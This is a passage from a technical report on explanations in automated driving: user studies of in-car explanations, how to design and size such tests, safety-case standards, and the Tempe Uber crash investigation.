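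The choices were hypothetical, and the mistakes were easy to spot because participants could see the pedestrian and watched the same scene with different messages. A passenger looking at her phone would probably not notice that the taxi's explanation named the wrong object, and an unnoticed error is more dangerous because it leaves her trust intact. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. They also note that explanations reduced overreliance in some studies and increased it in others. The difference may depend partly on whether people could check the explanations.

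Neither experiment included rides without explanations, so they can't show that even accurate explanations are better than none. The 2023 paper defends this choice by citing earlier evidence that placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, also have positive effects. But that evidence makes a control message more important, since people may be responding to the voice and not to the reasons.

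### From the laboratory to the road

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested displays in real vehicles on the road, using mixed reality to add graphics to the passenger's view. One display marked objects such as buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Another showed a heat map of dangerous areas, and a third combined the two. Each appeared either all the time or only when there was a risk. Marking the objects improved people's ratings of trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though the display gave no reasons.

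This seems to contradict the Stanford result, in which drivers preferred reasons, but Koo's "why" message was "Obstacle ahead", which gives much the same information as marking the obstacle. The participants also had different tasks, since the students were steering while Kim's passengers only had to watch. Findings about "what" and "why" are hard to compare unless researchers report the exact messages.

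According to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that took part in the study, the team used machine learning to simulate a vehicle's perception, and the heat map came from a network trained on crash data. The displays therefore didn't necessarily show how software that was driving worked. Testing displays like these can show what passengers find reassuring, but not whether their trust matched the reliability of a driving system.

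*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users raised mental effort. Kim and colleagues suggest using the estimated risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly if passengers feel overwhelmed. In DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, the Michigan researcher Lionel Robert reports that spoken explanations built trust only when they came before the car acted. An explanation of the taxi's sudden stop would usually come too late to build trust, though it could still let the passenger know whether to stay in the car.

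Each setting can answer some questions better than others.

| Setting | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online video | Comparing many messages with many people | Nobody has to act or is in danger |
| Simulator | Measuring takeovers in dangerous scenes | People know they can't be hurt, and sessions are short |
| On-road study | Reactions to real traffic and motion | Researchers can't safely stage serious failures |
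| Deployed service | Habits that develop over months | A company can't responsibly give riders false messages |

The least evidence comes from deployed services. Tesla and Waymo show passengers what their cars detect, but neither appears to have published a controlled comparison of people who see these displays and people who don't.

### Preferring one explanation to another

Researchers often test explanations by asking people which of two they prefer. In *UniDrive*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that describes the main danger in a driving video and draws a box around it. They showed 30 difficult scenes to 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32. Each scene came with two explanations side by side, one from UniDrive and one from an older model, Video-LLaMA.

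| Which explanation is better? | UniDrive | Video-LLaMA | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| More accurate | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| From an AI they would trust more in their own car | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

The preference is clear and probably not due to chance, even though the 750 judgments on each question came from only 25 people. But a win means only that one explanation was better than the other. If Video-LLaMA's explanation left out a pedestrian and UniDrive's included her but gave the wrong direction for her, UniDrive's should win despite that error.

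People also preferred UniDrive on trust more often than on accuracy, by 5.2 percentage points. This means that in at least 39 of the 750 judgments, they trusted it more without finding it more accurate. They may have responded to its detail or its confident wording.

Gao and colleagues describe a case in which UniDrive overlooked a pedestrian in the car's lane. It described a vehicle parked on the right and advised moving slightly and passing, when the correct advice was to brake and yield. The explanation sounds sensible, and a driver who trusted it might have hit the pedestrian. The user study didn't measure whether people would notice such a mistake, how they would drive after reading the explanation, or whether they would do better without one.

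Ratings of single explanations have the same limits. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* found that people were more satisfied with factual explanations than with none, by 0.19 points, and that emotionally worded ones had an advantage of 0.37. A warmer tone may make the ride more pleasant, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the car is about to fail.

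### Setting up a sound test

Suppose a company wants to show that spoken reasons help people supervise a Level 2 car. A test could go as follows.

1. **Task.** Drivers supervise the car in a simulator for an hour. It handles most of the drive correctly but fails in six scenes, which come at irregular intervals so that nobody can guess when to pay attention.
2. **Control message.** One group hears the reasons. Another hears a message of the same length, in the same voice and at the same moments, that gives no reason, such as "Automated driving is switched on". Any difference between them then comes from the content. A silent group can be added to find out whether talking to drivers helps or distracts them. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance* (2024), a study of driver coaching, included a group without explanations for comparison.
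3. **Wrong explanations.** A further group hears true reasons for most of the drive and false ones in some later scenes. These should preferably be mistakes that the company's own system has made.
4. **Behaviour.** The main measure is the time between a failure becoming visible and the driver braking or steering. Testers also count needless takeovers and record how close the car came to a collision. Questions about trust can wait until the end, so that they don't interrupt the supervision.

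The most important scenes are those in which the car fails and the message is false.

| Scene | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for a pedestrian | "Slowing for a pedestrian" | "Slowing for a cyclist" |
| The car hasn't detected a stopped lorry | "Road clear, keeping speed" | "Slowing for the lorry ahead" |

When a car's software misses a lorry ahead, the message "Road clear, keeping speed" accurately reports what the software is doing, although the road is not clear. An attentive driver who hears it can tell that the car has missed the lorry. If the message is "Slowing for the lorry ahead" but the car is not slowing, it reassures her when she needs to brake. If drivers who hear this second message react later than the control group, the message is causing overreliance.

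The company should choose its main measure before the test begins, because with six measures to choose from, it has six chances of finding an effect by luck. It also has to include drivers who never take over, for example by recording the time until the collision. Leaving them out would make a message look better if it caused the slowest drivers not to respond at all, because their times would be missing from the results.

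### How many people to test

For two separate groups and a measure such as takeover time, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the message makes no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

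For *d* = 0.5: *n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 63

For *d* = 0.3: *n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 175

If takeover times have a standard deviation of one second, *d* = 0.5 is a difference of half a second, or about 14 metres at 100 km/h. A difference of 0.3 seconds is about 8 metres, which could still determine whether a car stops in time. The three groups in the example would need 189 people in total to detect the larger difference and 525 to detect the smaller one. Comparing both message groups with the control group creates two opportunities for a false positive, and correcting for that raises the number needed to detect the larger difference from 63 to about 76 per group.

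By the same formula, an experiment with groups of 16, such as the Stanford one, can reliably detect only differences of at least about one standard deviation. If the 2026 study of explanatory displays had 32 people per group, it could reliably detect differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. That study didn't find faster takeovers, but the displays could still have a smaller benefit or harm.

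A company that wants to show that its message does no harm also needs a large sample. If the authority would accept a slowdown of up to 0.3 seconds and the message really makes no difference, the company again needs about 175 people per group to rule out a larger slowdown. Testing each person many times makes their average more precise, but ten drives by one person can't replace one drive by each of ten people.

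Who takes part in a test matters as much as how many people do. The students in Koo's study were 18 to 27, the participants in Kaufman's had an average age of 23.6, and UniDrive's judges were 20 to 32. A car sold to the public will also have drivers in their seventies, who may react more slowly or find a spoken message harder to hear. The test should include enough of them to report their results separately.

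If the message passes in the simulator, the company can try it on real journeys, using only true messages. A taxi service could show passengers the reason after a sudden stop on a random half of its rides, then compare with the other half how often passengers call for help, ask to get out or unbuckle their seat belts before the taxi moves off again.

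## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

A company may also offer an explanation to an authority, usually as part of the safety case that the new UN rules will require. An assessor then has to decide what, if anything, the explanation shows about the vehicle's safety.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim. An argument divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes. The taxi company's case might include this part:

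- **Top claim:** Within the ODD, needless hard stops don't create an unreasonable risk for the traffic behind.
- **Claim A:** Such stops are rare. The evidence is a count from road and simulator driving.
- **Claim B:** The company has found the main cause and removed it. The evidence is an explanation of past stops, plus replays of the same scenes with the new software.
- **Claim C:** The company would notice if the stops returned. The evidence is its monitoring procedure and early results.

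Only claim B needs an explanation, and that explanation needs evidence of its own.

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows assumptions and context alongside the claims and evidence (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). An assessor can challenge either the assumptions or the context. For claim B, the context would include the software version, and one assumption might be that the replayed images are close enough to what the cameras would see.

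A company can build a safety case without explanations from the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a pedestrian emergency-braking component whose models don't explain their outputs.

### What the technical standards require

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A company that claims to follow one must meet the requirements in its normative parts. Informative annexes, notes and examples contain only guidance, so a standard can cover explainability without requiring it.

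| Document | Normative part most relevant to explanations | Informative or illustrative part |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Some form of safety case | – |
| ISO 21448 | Finding the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour | All annexes, including guidance on machine learning |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Identifying AI errors, faults and insufficiencies | All annexes, including the one on explainability |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Requirements for design, verification, validation and operation | Annex on AI |
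| UL 4600 | A structured safety argument | Many of the prompts that follow each requirement |
| AMLAS | Statements with "shall", such as recording why the company chose a type of model | Notes and examples |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, ISO, 2022) covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough, such as a network that mistakes a bag for a pedestrian. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports that ISO 21448 recommends analysing interpretability to show that a model's decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts. A company can make this a pass/fail test. The recommendation probably comes from Annex D.2, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) identifies as the part on machine learning.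 ISO (2022) labels all the annexes informative, which means they are not binding.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. Its introduction states that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast, for detailed requirements on processes or products, so it concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property in Annex D, which is informative (non-binding), while clause 13.3 requires companies to identify AI errors and the weaknesses behind them. A company therefore has to analyse what can go wrong in its network, but it can largely choose how.

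ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), describes the safety case for a whole automated driving system and puts its material on AI in an informative annex. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO/TS 5083 as complementary to UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision.

UL 4600 leaves more to the company. Each clause sets a requirement and adds prompts about things the company might have missed, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Underwriters Laboratories, its publisher, notes that the standard requires no particular technology and sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. The company defines what "safe" means in its own safety case, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, and must then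 show that the vehicle meets that definition.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides assurance into six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and provides a reusable argument for each. In one example, it recommends decision trees for some medical problems because clinicians can understand the basis for a decision. In the next, it suggests deep neural networks for recognising objects on the road. A taxi company could therefore choose an opaque network and still follow the guidance, provided it records and justifies the choice.

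Paterson and colleagues apply AMLAS to a road-sign detector. They describe a car on a motorway that recognises a sign correctly but misjudges its position, and so might stop on the main carriageway for a sign meant only for vehicles leaving it. A heat map of that stop would highlight the sign and look sensible, even though the car had misjudged where the sign was. They also note that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, not for large language models, so a company would have to adapt it for a VLA. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with these newer systems.

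These requirements may soon change. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### Three levels of causal question

Priyadershi and colleagues asked which explanation methods can supply the evidence these standards call for. They base their answer on Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Here *X* is whether there is a bag and *Y* is whether the taxi brakes hard.

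| Level | Notation | Question about the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | P(*Y* given *X*) | In recorded scenes, does it brake hard more often when there is a bag? |
| 2. Intervention | P(*Y* given do(*X*)) | If testers put a bag in the road, does it brake hard more often? |
| 3. Counterfactual | *Yₓ* for one event | Would it have made this particular stop without the bag? |

The first two questions can have different answers. Suppose the company has 20,000 recorded scenes:

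| | Scenes with a bag | Hard stops | Scenes without a bag | Hard stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy | 400 | 40 (10%) | 1,600 | 160 (10%) |
| Calm | 100 | 1 (1%) | 17,900 | 179 (1%) |
| All | 500 | 41 (8.2%) | 19,500 | 339 (1.7%) |

Overall, the taxi brakes hard nearly five times as often when there is a bag in the road. But when windy and calm days are considered separately, the bag makes no difference. If wind is the only other factor, putting a bag in the road would not change how often the taxi brakes hard. Wind is a confounder because it brings both more bags and more of whatever the taxi is actually braking for, perhaps swaying branches. An engineer who relied on the overall figures would retrain the network on bags, and the needless stops would continue.

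### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues used AMLAS, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to derive 19 criteria for the evidence a company needs at seven stages of a system's life. They scored six kinds of explanation against every criterion. A method gets 2 points if its output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it partly satisfies it and 0 if it fails.

| Method | What it produces | Satisfies | Partly | Fails |
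|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram with arrows from causes to effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path from an outcome back to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Changed scene with a different outcome | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| VLA's reasoning trace | Written action, target and reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

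The scores depend only on the type of output, not on how well someone applies the method. Priyadershi and colleagues call an output of the right type "admissible", even if it is incorrect.

Hazard identification has four criteria:

1. The output contains a directed chain from an input condition to hazardous behaviour.
2. It gives the size of the effect.
3. It controls for confounders, such as the wind.
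4. It lists the conditions that trigger the behaviour.

A structural causal model satisfies all four and gets 8 points. The best method outside the two causal ones is the counterfactual explanation, with 3. On the first criterion, for example, it gets a point because it shows one path at a time, while SHAP gets none because a ranked list has no arrows. The gap is the difference divided by the highest possible score:

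gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria)

gap = (8 − 3) / (2 × 4) = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a stage needs a causal method if the gap is at least 30 per cent.

| Stage | Criteria | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | None |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | None (reasoning traces lead) |
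| Verification | 2 | None |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | None |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

The same three stages qualify at any threshold up to 50 per cent. Their gaps also stay above 30 per cent if any single score changes by one step, although the gap for data management can fall to 33 per cent.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on one of Nvidia's VLAs. They compared each of 1,996 real driving clips with 39 damaged versions of it. Some of the data for these clips came from an earlier study, *Lost in Fog*. The seven types of damage were brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor.

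The structural causal model scored best but missed much of what happened. At the strictest statistical setting, it linked only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned path. A looser setting added fog. The statistical test was too weak to detect the effects of motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor, even though comparing the clean and damaged clips showed that all seven types of damage affected the path. If a company had used this model's diagram in a safety case, the authority could have concluded that rain was harmless.

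In one scene, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal, and the researchers had made the images too bright. The planned path changed a lot, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth, behind features such as the shape of the path. The causal model's anomaly signal pointed to a symptom, and the written reason didn't change at all. The unchanged reason isn't independent evidence against reasoning traces, because the researchers picked the scene from cases where the written reason stayed the same.

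SHAP did better across all such cases, ranking the real disturbance among its top five inputs 52.9 per cent of the time. But it was explaining a separate statistical model that accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in how far the path moved, so some of SHAP's errors may come from that model.

The pilot study's attempt to diagnose causes matters most for crash investigation. The scoring calls for a causal method at this stage, but the one tested correctly identified the disturbance from its effects 30.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common disturbance would have been right 30.8 per cent of the time.

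### How far the scoring can be trusted

Priyadershi and colleagues did all the scoring themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat it blind, and promise to downgrade any verdict those raters contest. All four researchers work for Nvidia, and the pilot used Nvidia's data and model. The scores don't obviously favor the company, though, since the written reasons its driving models produce fail seven criteria.

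A bigger difficulty is that the result depends on what "cause" means. Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards as requiring causal evidence in Pearl's sense, and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Safety engineers often use the word more loosely. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses a causal model to organise safety arguments and their evidence. ISO likewise proposes a causal model for understanding where an AI system's insufficiencies come from. Under this looser reading, an engineer could draw the chain by hand, from the bag to the false label to the braking, and test each link by replaying the scene.

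Two of the four criteria for hazard identification, effect size and confounding, are also interpretations of the clauses rather than direct requirements. The scoring draws on ISO/PAS 8800 for three of the four criteria, but ISO puts hazard analysis outside that document's scope. The clauses concern safety analysis of the AI system, so the 62.5 per cent is better understood as a result about that analysis than about finding hazards for the whole vehicle.

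Priyadershi and colleagues' comparison of clean and damaged clips is an experiment, although they describe it as correlational. They damaged the images and kept the rest of each clip the same, so the comparison answers Pearl's second question directly. SHAP's place in the hierarchy depends on how engineers use it. Running the taxi's planner with the bag removed is an intervention on the planner's input, whereas fitting SHAP to a table of past drives gives only associations.

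Under either reading, a heat map or a ranked list doesn't contain a chain of causes, so a company that needs to show one must also provide other evidence. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that such methods can still help engineers decide what to investigate.

### What certification experts expect

In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI explanation and certification, all with ties to Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Several had used explanations successfully to find errors in models, check whether a model was plausible, or understand their data. They also described projects that failed because the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations or lacked time to study them, or because a method gave different results when repeated. SHAP was popular, even among people who doubted its reliability, because it is free and easy to use.

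The experts disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected them to matter little, because performance thresholds already exist or because explanations of complex systems can't be robust and complete. Others thought they should count because they help find defects early, but only as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that explainability can't truly be measured, or at least not without user studies.

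Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form that a standard requires, and assume that it is correct. This is risky with explanations, which can be false even when nobody intends to deceive. UL 4600 has a similar weakness. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, it requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. A misleading heat map could pass that audit if the company had filed it under the right claim, unless the developers' own technical review caught it.

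Another expert pointed out that testers of ordinary software assume a program that handles one input correctly will also handle similar inputs correctly. This assumption fails for neural networks. The same caution should apply to explanations, since a true account of one stop may not hold for a similar one.

The researchers recruited the experts from their own contacts, so the interviews show the range of opinion better than how common each view is. The experts wanted clear guidance on which method to use when. Priyadershi and colleagues made a first attempt to provide it, but their work helps only with choosing a type of evidence. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had already noted a lack of concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. Newer tests that delete objects or edit reasons can at least expose many false explanations.

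### Accepting, limiting or rejecting an explanation

An assessor can start by listing reasons why the explanation might fail to support the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls such reasons "argument defeaters" and provides templates for them. For claim B, the assessor could ask:

- Does the claim need a cause, a frequency or only a lead for further testing, and can this type of explanation provide it?
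- Did the explanation come from the same software version that drives the taxi?
- Has anyone tried to prove it wrong, for example by removing the supposed cause?
- Did the company test it on all the relevant events, or only on those that it chose?
- Could fixing the supposed cause create a new danger?

Suppose the company blames plastic bags for 200 needless stops. Testers remove the bag from each recording and run the old software again. The taxi now drives on in 150 cases, so the bag was necessary for those stops, and the assessor should limit the explanation to them. The taxi still brakes in the other 50, which the company has to test for further causes, including causes that act together.

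The new software then has to drive past the bags without becoming less careful around people. If a network has learned to ignore pale, fluttering objects, it may also ignore a pedestrian in a white raincoat. Even a perfect result in 300 varied scenes with such pedestrians could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent. That rate may be too high when lives are at risk, so the company might need to test many more scenes.

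| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The type fits the claim, and the explanation passes tests across the events that the claim covers | Removing the bag prevents nearly all the stops, and the company accounts for the exceptions |
| Limit | It holds only in some conditions, or has only suggested where to look | It passes in daylight but nobody has tested it at night |
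| Reject | It can't support this type of claim, comes from a different model, or fails the tests | A heat map of one stop, offered as proof that such stops are rare |

After rejecting an explanation, the assessor removes it from the safety case and checks whether the remaining evidence supports the top claim. If claim B fails but the counts show that needless stops are rare enough, the authority could still approve the taxi. If the counts depend on the fix having worked, the company needs new counts from the current software.

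## Explaining a crash after it has happened

Unlike an assessor, a crash investigator has to account for one particular event by working backwards from it. For the taxi that stopped for a plastic bag, she needs to answer five questions:

1. **Sensing.** When did the cameras and laser scanner first pick up the bag?
2. **Classification.** What did the software label it, and did the label change?
3. **Planning.** What did the software expect the object to do, and what path and speed did it choose?
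4. **Action.** When did the brakes come on, how hard, and which component ordered them?
5. **Alternatives.** Would the van still have hit the taxi if the bag had been absent or the braking gentler?

Answering these questions in order helps the investigator locate the fault. A wrong label points to perception, while a needless stop despite a correct label points to the planner. She can answer the first four questions from recordings, but the fifth takes a calculation or an experiment.

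### What the recorders store

Many cars carry an event data recorder (EDR), which stores a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) advised the British government on what automated vehicles should record. It notes that an EDR typically starts recording only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so it may store nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. A 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would extend EDR recording to such collisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on recorders also settled on ten samples a second instead of two for the next version, despite industry objections. At 100 km/h, that means one sample every 2.8 metres instead of every 14.

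The new UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which stores two kinds of data. The first is a log of time-stamped flags for events such as the system being switched on or off, leaving its ODD, asking a person to take over or beginning an emergency manoeuvre. The second is a more detailed recording that starts with a triggering event such as a collision and includes the vehicle's movements and sensor data.

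The detailed recording includes camera images. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments to both UN texts in spring 2026 made the images mandatory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that GRVA adopted revised versions in May, and the texts went to the vote in June. If the van hit the taxi just as it came to a halt, the images would show the bag and the braking but not the last two seconds of the nine-second stop.

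Some engineers thought seven seconds was longer than necessary. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommended five seconds, arguing that no evidence showed a longer recording would change any crash analysis.

Doherty (2021) writes in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that the UN group wants data that can "establish the cause of any crash". The DSSAD can show who or what was driving, which often matters for liability, and the order of events. The group agreed on a definition of "detected objects" in February 2026, so investigators may also learn that the network labelled an object "pedestrian", but not why it chose that label.

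In June 2026 regulators were still debating how sharp the images need to be, according to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026). They have also postponed work on near misses to a second phase, so if the van had stopped in time, the taxi's needless braking might have left only a few flags in the record, or nothing.

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued more broadly that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. They called it ethical because they considered it essential to holding people accountable when a robot causes harm. A continuous recording would include near misses, but somebody would still have to interpret a neural network's recorded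 internal states.

### Tempe, second by second

The best public example of such an investigation is still that of the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done.

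| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path of the woman | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle (radar) | None | Kept going |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Kept going |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary | Kept going |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Kept going |
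| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary | Kept going |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | – | Safety driver took the wheel |

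The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because of the woman.

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and the system reported no faults, but the software failed to predict that she would keep walking across the road. This was mainly because of how it handled changes to the label it had given her. The software normally predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated her either as stationary or as travelling along the lane like a vehicle or bicycle.

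The road measurements in the report suggest that she covered about 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. Drawing a straight line through her positions would have put her in the car's lane about when she got there. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. To stop in that distance, it needed to brake at only

20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²

This was well below the 7 m/s² the system could apply. A correct prediction at that point would have left enough time for an ordinary stop.

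The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases, while the software checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres, such as braking hard for a plastic bag. The system did not alert the safety driver when the suppression began.

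That second of suppression may not explain the crash on its own, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. The effect of other designs can be estimated because the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Braking at once within both of Uber's limits | 56 km/h |
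| The same, with braking building up four times as fast | 37 km/h |
| Braking at 7 m/s² instantly | 28 km/h |
| Braking at 9 m/s² instantly, roughly what police found the car could do | Stops just short |

These estimates ignore brake response time and the extra time a slower car would have given her to walk clear. Still, removing only the suppression would have made a fairly small difference. The lost motion history mattered more because it used up the seconds in which gentle braking would have been enough.

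The NTSB also examined the actions of the safety driver and Uber. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. A recorder with a 14-second window would not have captured this pattern. Uber could have reviewed its cabin videos but rarely did, and it had recently removed the second person from its test cars.

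The NTSB found that the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because its design didn't consider people crossing away from crosswalks. Yet it also reported that the software could predict such a crossing for someone it kept labelling a pedestrian. Neither finding explains why the labels alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Even in this unusually well-documented crash, the software's behaviour is easiest to trace where engineers had written the rules.

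### The same crash with an end-to-end network

A pure end-to-end network would have left less to read.

| Question | Uber's system | Pure end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera, radar and lidar data | The same, if the company keeps them |
| Classification | Every label and when it changed | None |
| Planning | The woman's predicted path and the car's planned one | The car's planned path |
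| Action | Speed, steering, braking and alerts | The same |
| Alternatives | Change one rule and rerun the software | Change the scene and rerun the network |

The investigator could see from the planned paths that the car was set to drive on until shortly before impact. She couldn't tell from them whether the network had failed to respond to the woman at all or had responded as if the woman would stay in the next lane. She could test this by replaying the scene with the woman standing still, walking faster or missing. If the path stayed the same each time, the network was effectively not responding to the woman. The investigator would still not know which part of the network to repair.

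The "detected objects" in a DSSAD fit this design badly. A company could add a separate detector to produce them, but the recorder might then store labels that the planner never used.

Preserving such a network's complete inputs and exact software is more useful than recording more labels. With both, engineers can usually run the network again and recover its internal numbers at any moment before the crash. A DSSAD's images may not be enough, because they may be less sharp than those the network received and leave out its other sensors. Complete inputs are large but manageable. Eleven cameras, each producing 20 uncompressed frames a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels, would fill about 19 gigabytes in 14 seconds. An authority could require the company to preserve this data after every injury, along with the network's weights, its settings, the map and any random seeds.

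### Replaying the crash

After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done. Uber's system had switched it off, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. This is fairly strong evidence that switching off the factory system mattered, but Volvo's model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed.

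Uber replayed sensor data from the crash through newer software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before it. The new software kept an object's motion history when its label changed, let braking build up faster and no longer suppressed it.

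The replay suggests that the new version would have handled this scene better. It doesn't show which change made the difference, because the September 2018 software contained all of these changes and others too. To find the cause, engineers should start with the version that crashed and run it four times:

- unchanged, to check that it reproduces the original decisions
- with the motion history kept
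- without the suppression
- with both changes

The last run matters because causes can act together, as in the lane change with two sufficient reasons. If the unchanged version doesn't reproduce the crash, something is missing from the replay, and the other results are hard to interpret. This method may not be available for a trained network, because retraining it to correct one fault can alter its behaviour in other scenes, so there may be no version that differs in only one respect. In that case, keeping the old network and changing the scene is a cleaner test.

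Any replay also becomes less certain once the simulated car does something the real car did not. If it brakes four seconds before impact, its cameras are then further from the woman than they were in the recording, so the simulator has to generate the later images. It also has to predict how she would have reacted. Video from the real car shows her looking towards it about one second before impact, and she might have stopped or hurried if it had been moving more slowly.

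A successful replay can also hide a new problem. Software that brakes for everything would pass the Tempe test, but it would also stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags. The NTSB asked Uber about this, and Uber reported no increase in false alarms after the changes. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), well below the speed of the crash.

### When the company holds the evidence

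Uber supplied the NTSB with the data and a playback of the crash. Investigators compared the car's movements with data from Volvo's modules, which covered 8 to 15 seconds, and found them consistent. They had no independent source for checking the labels and predicted paths.

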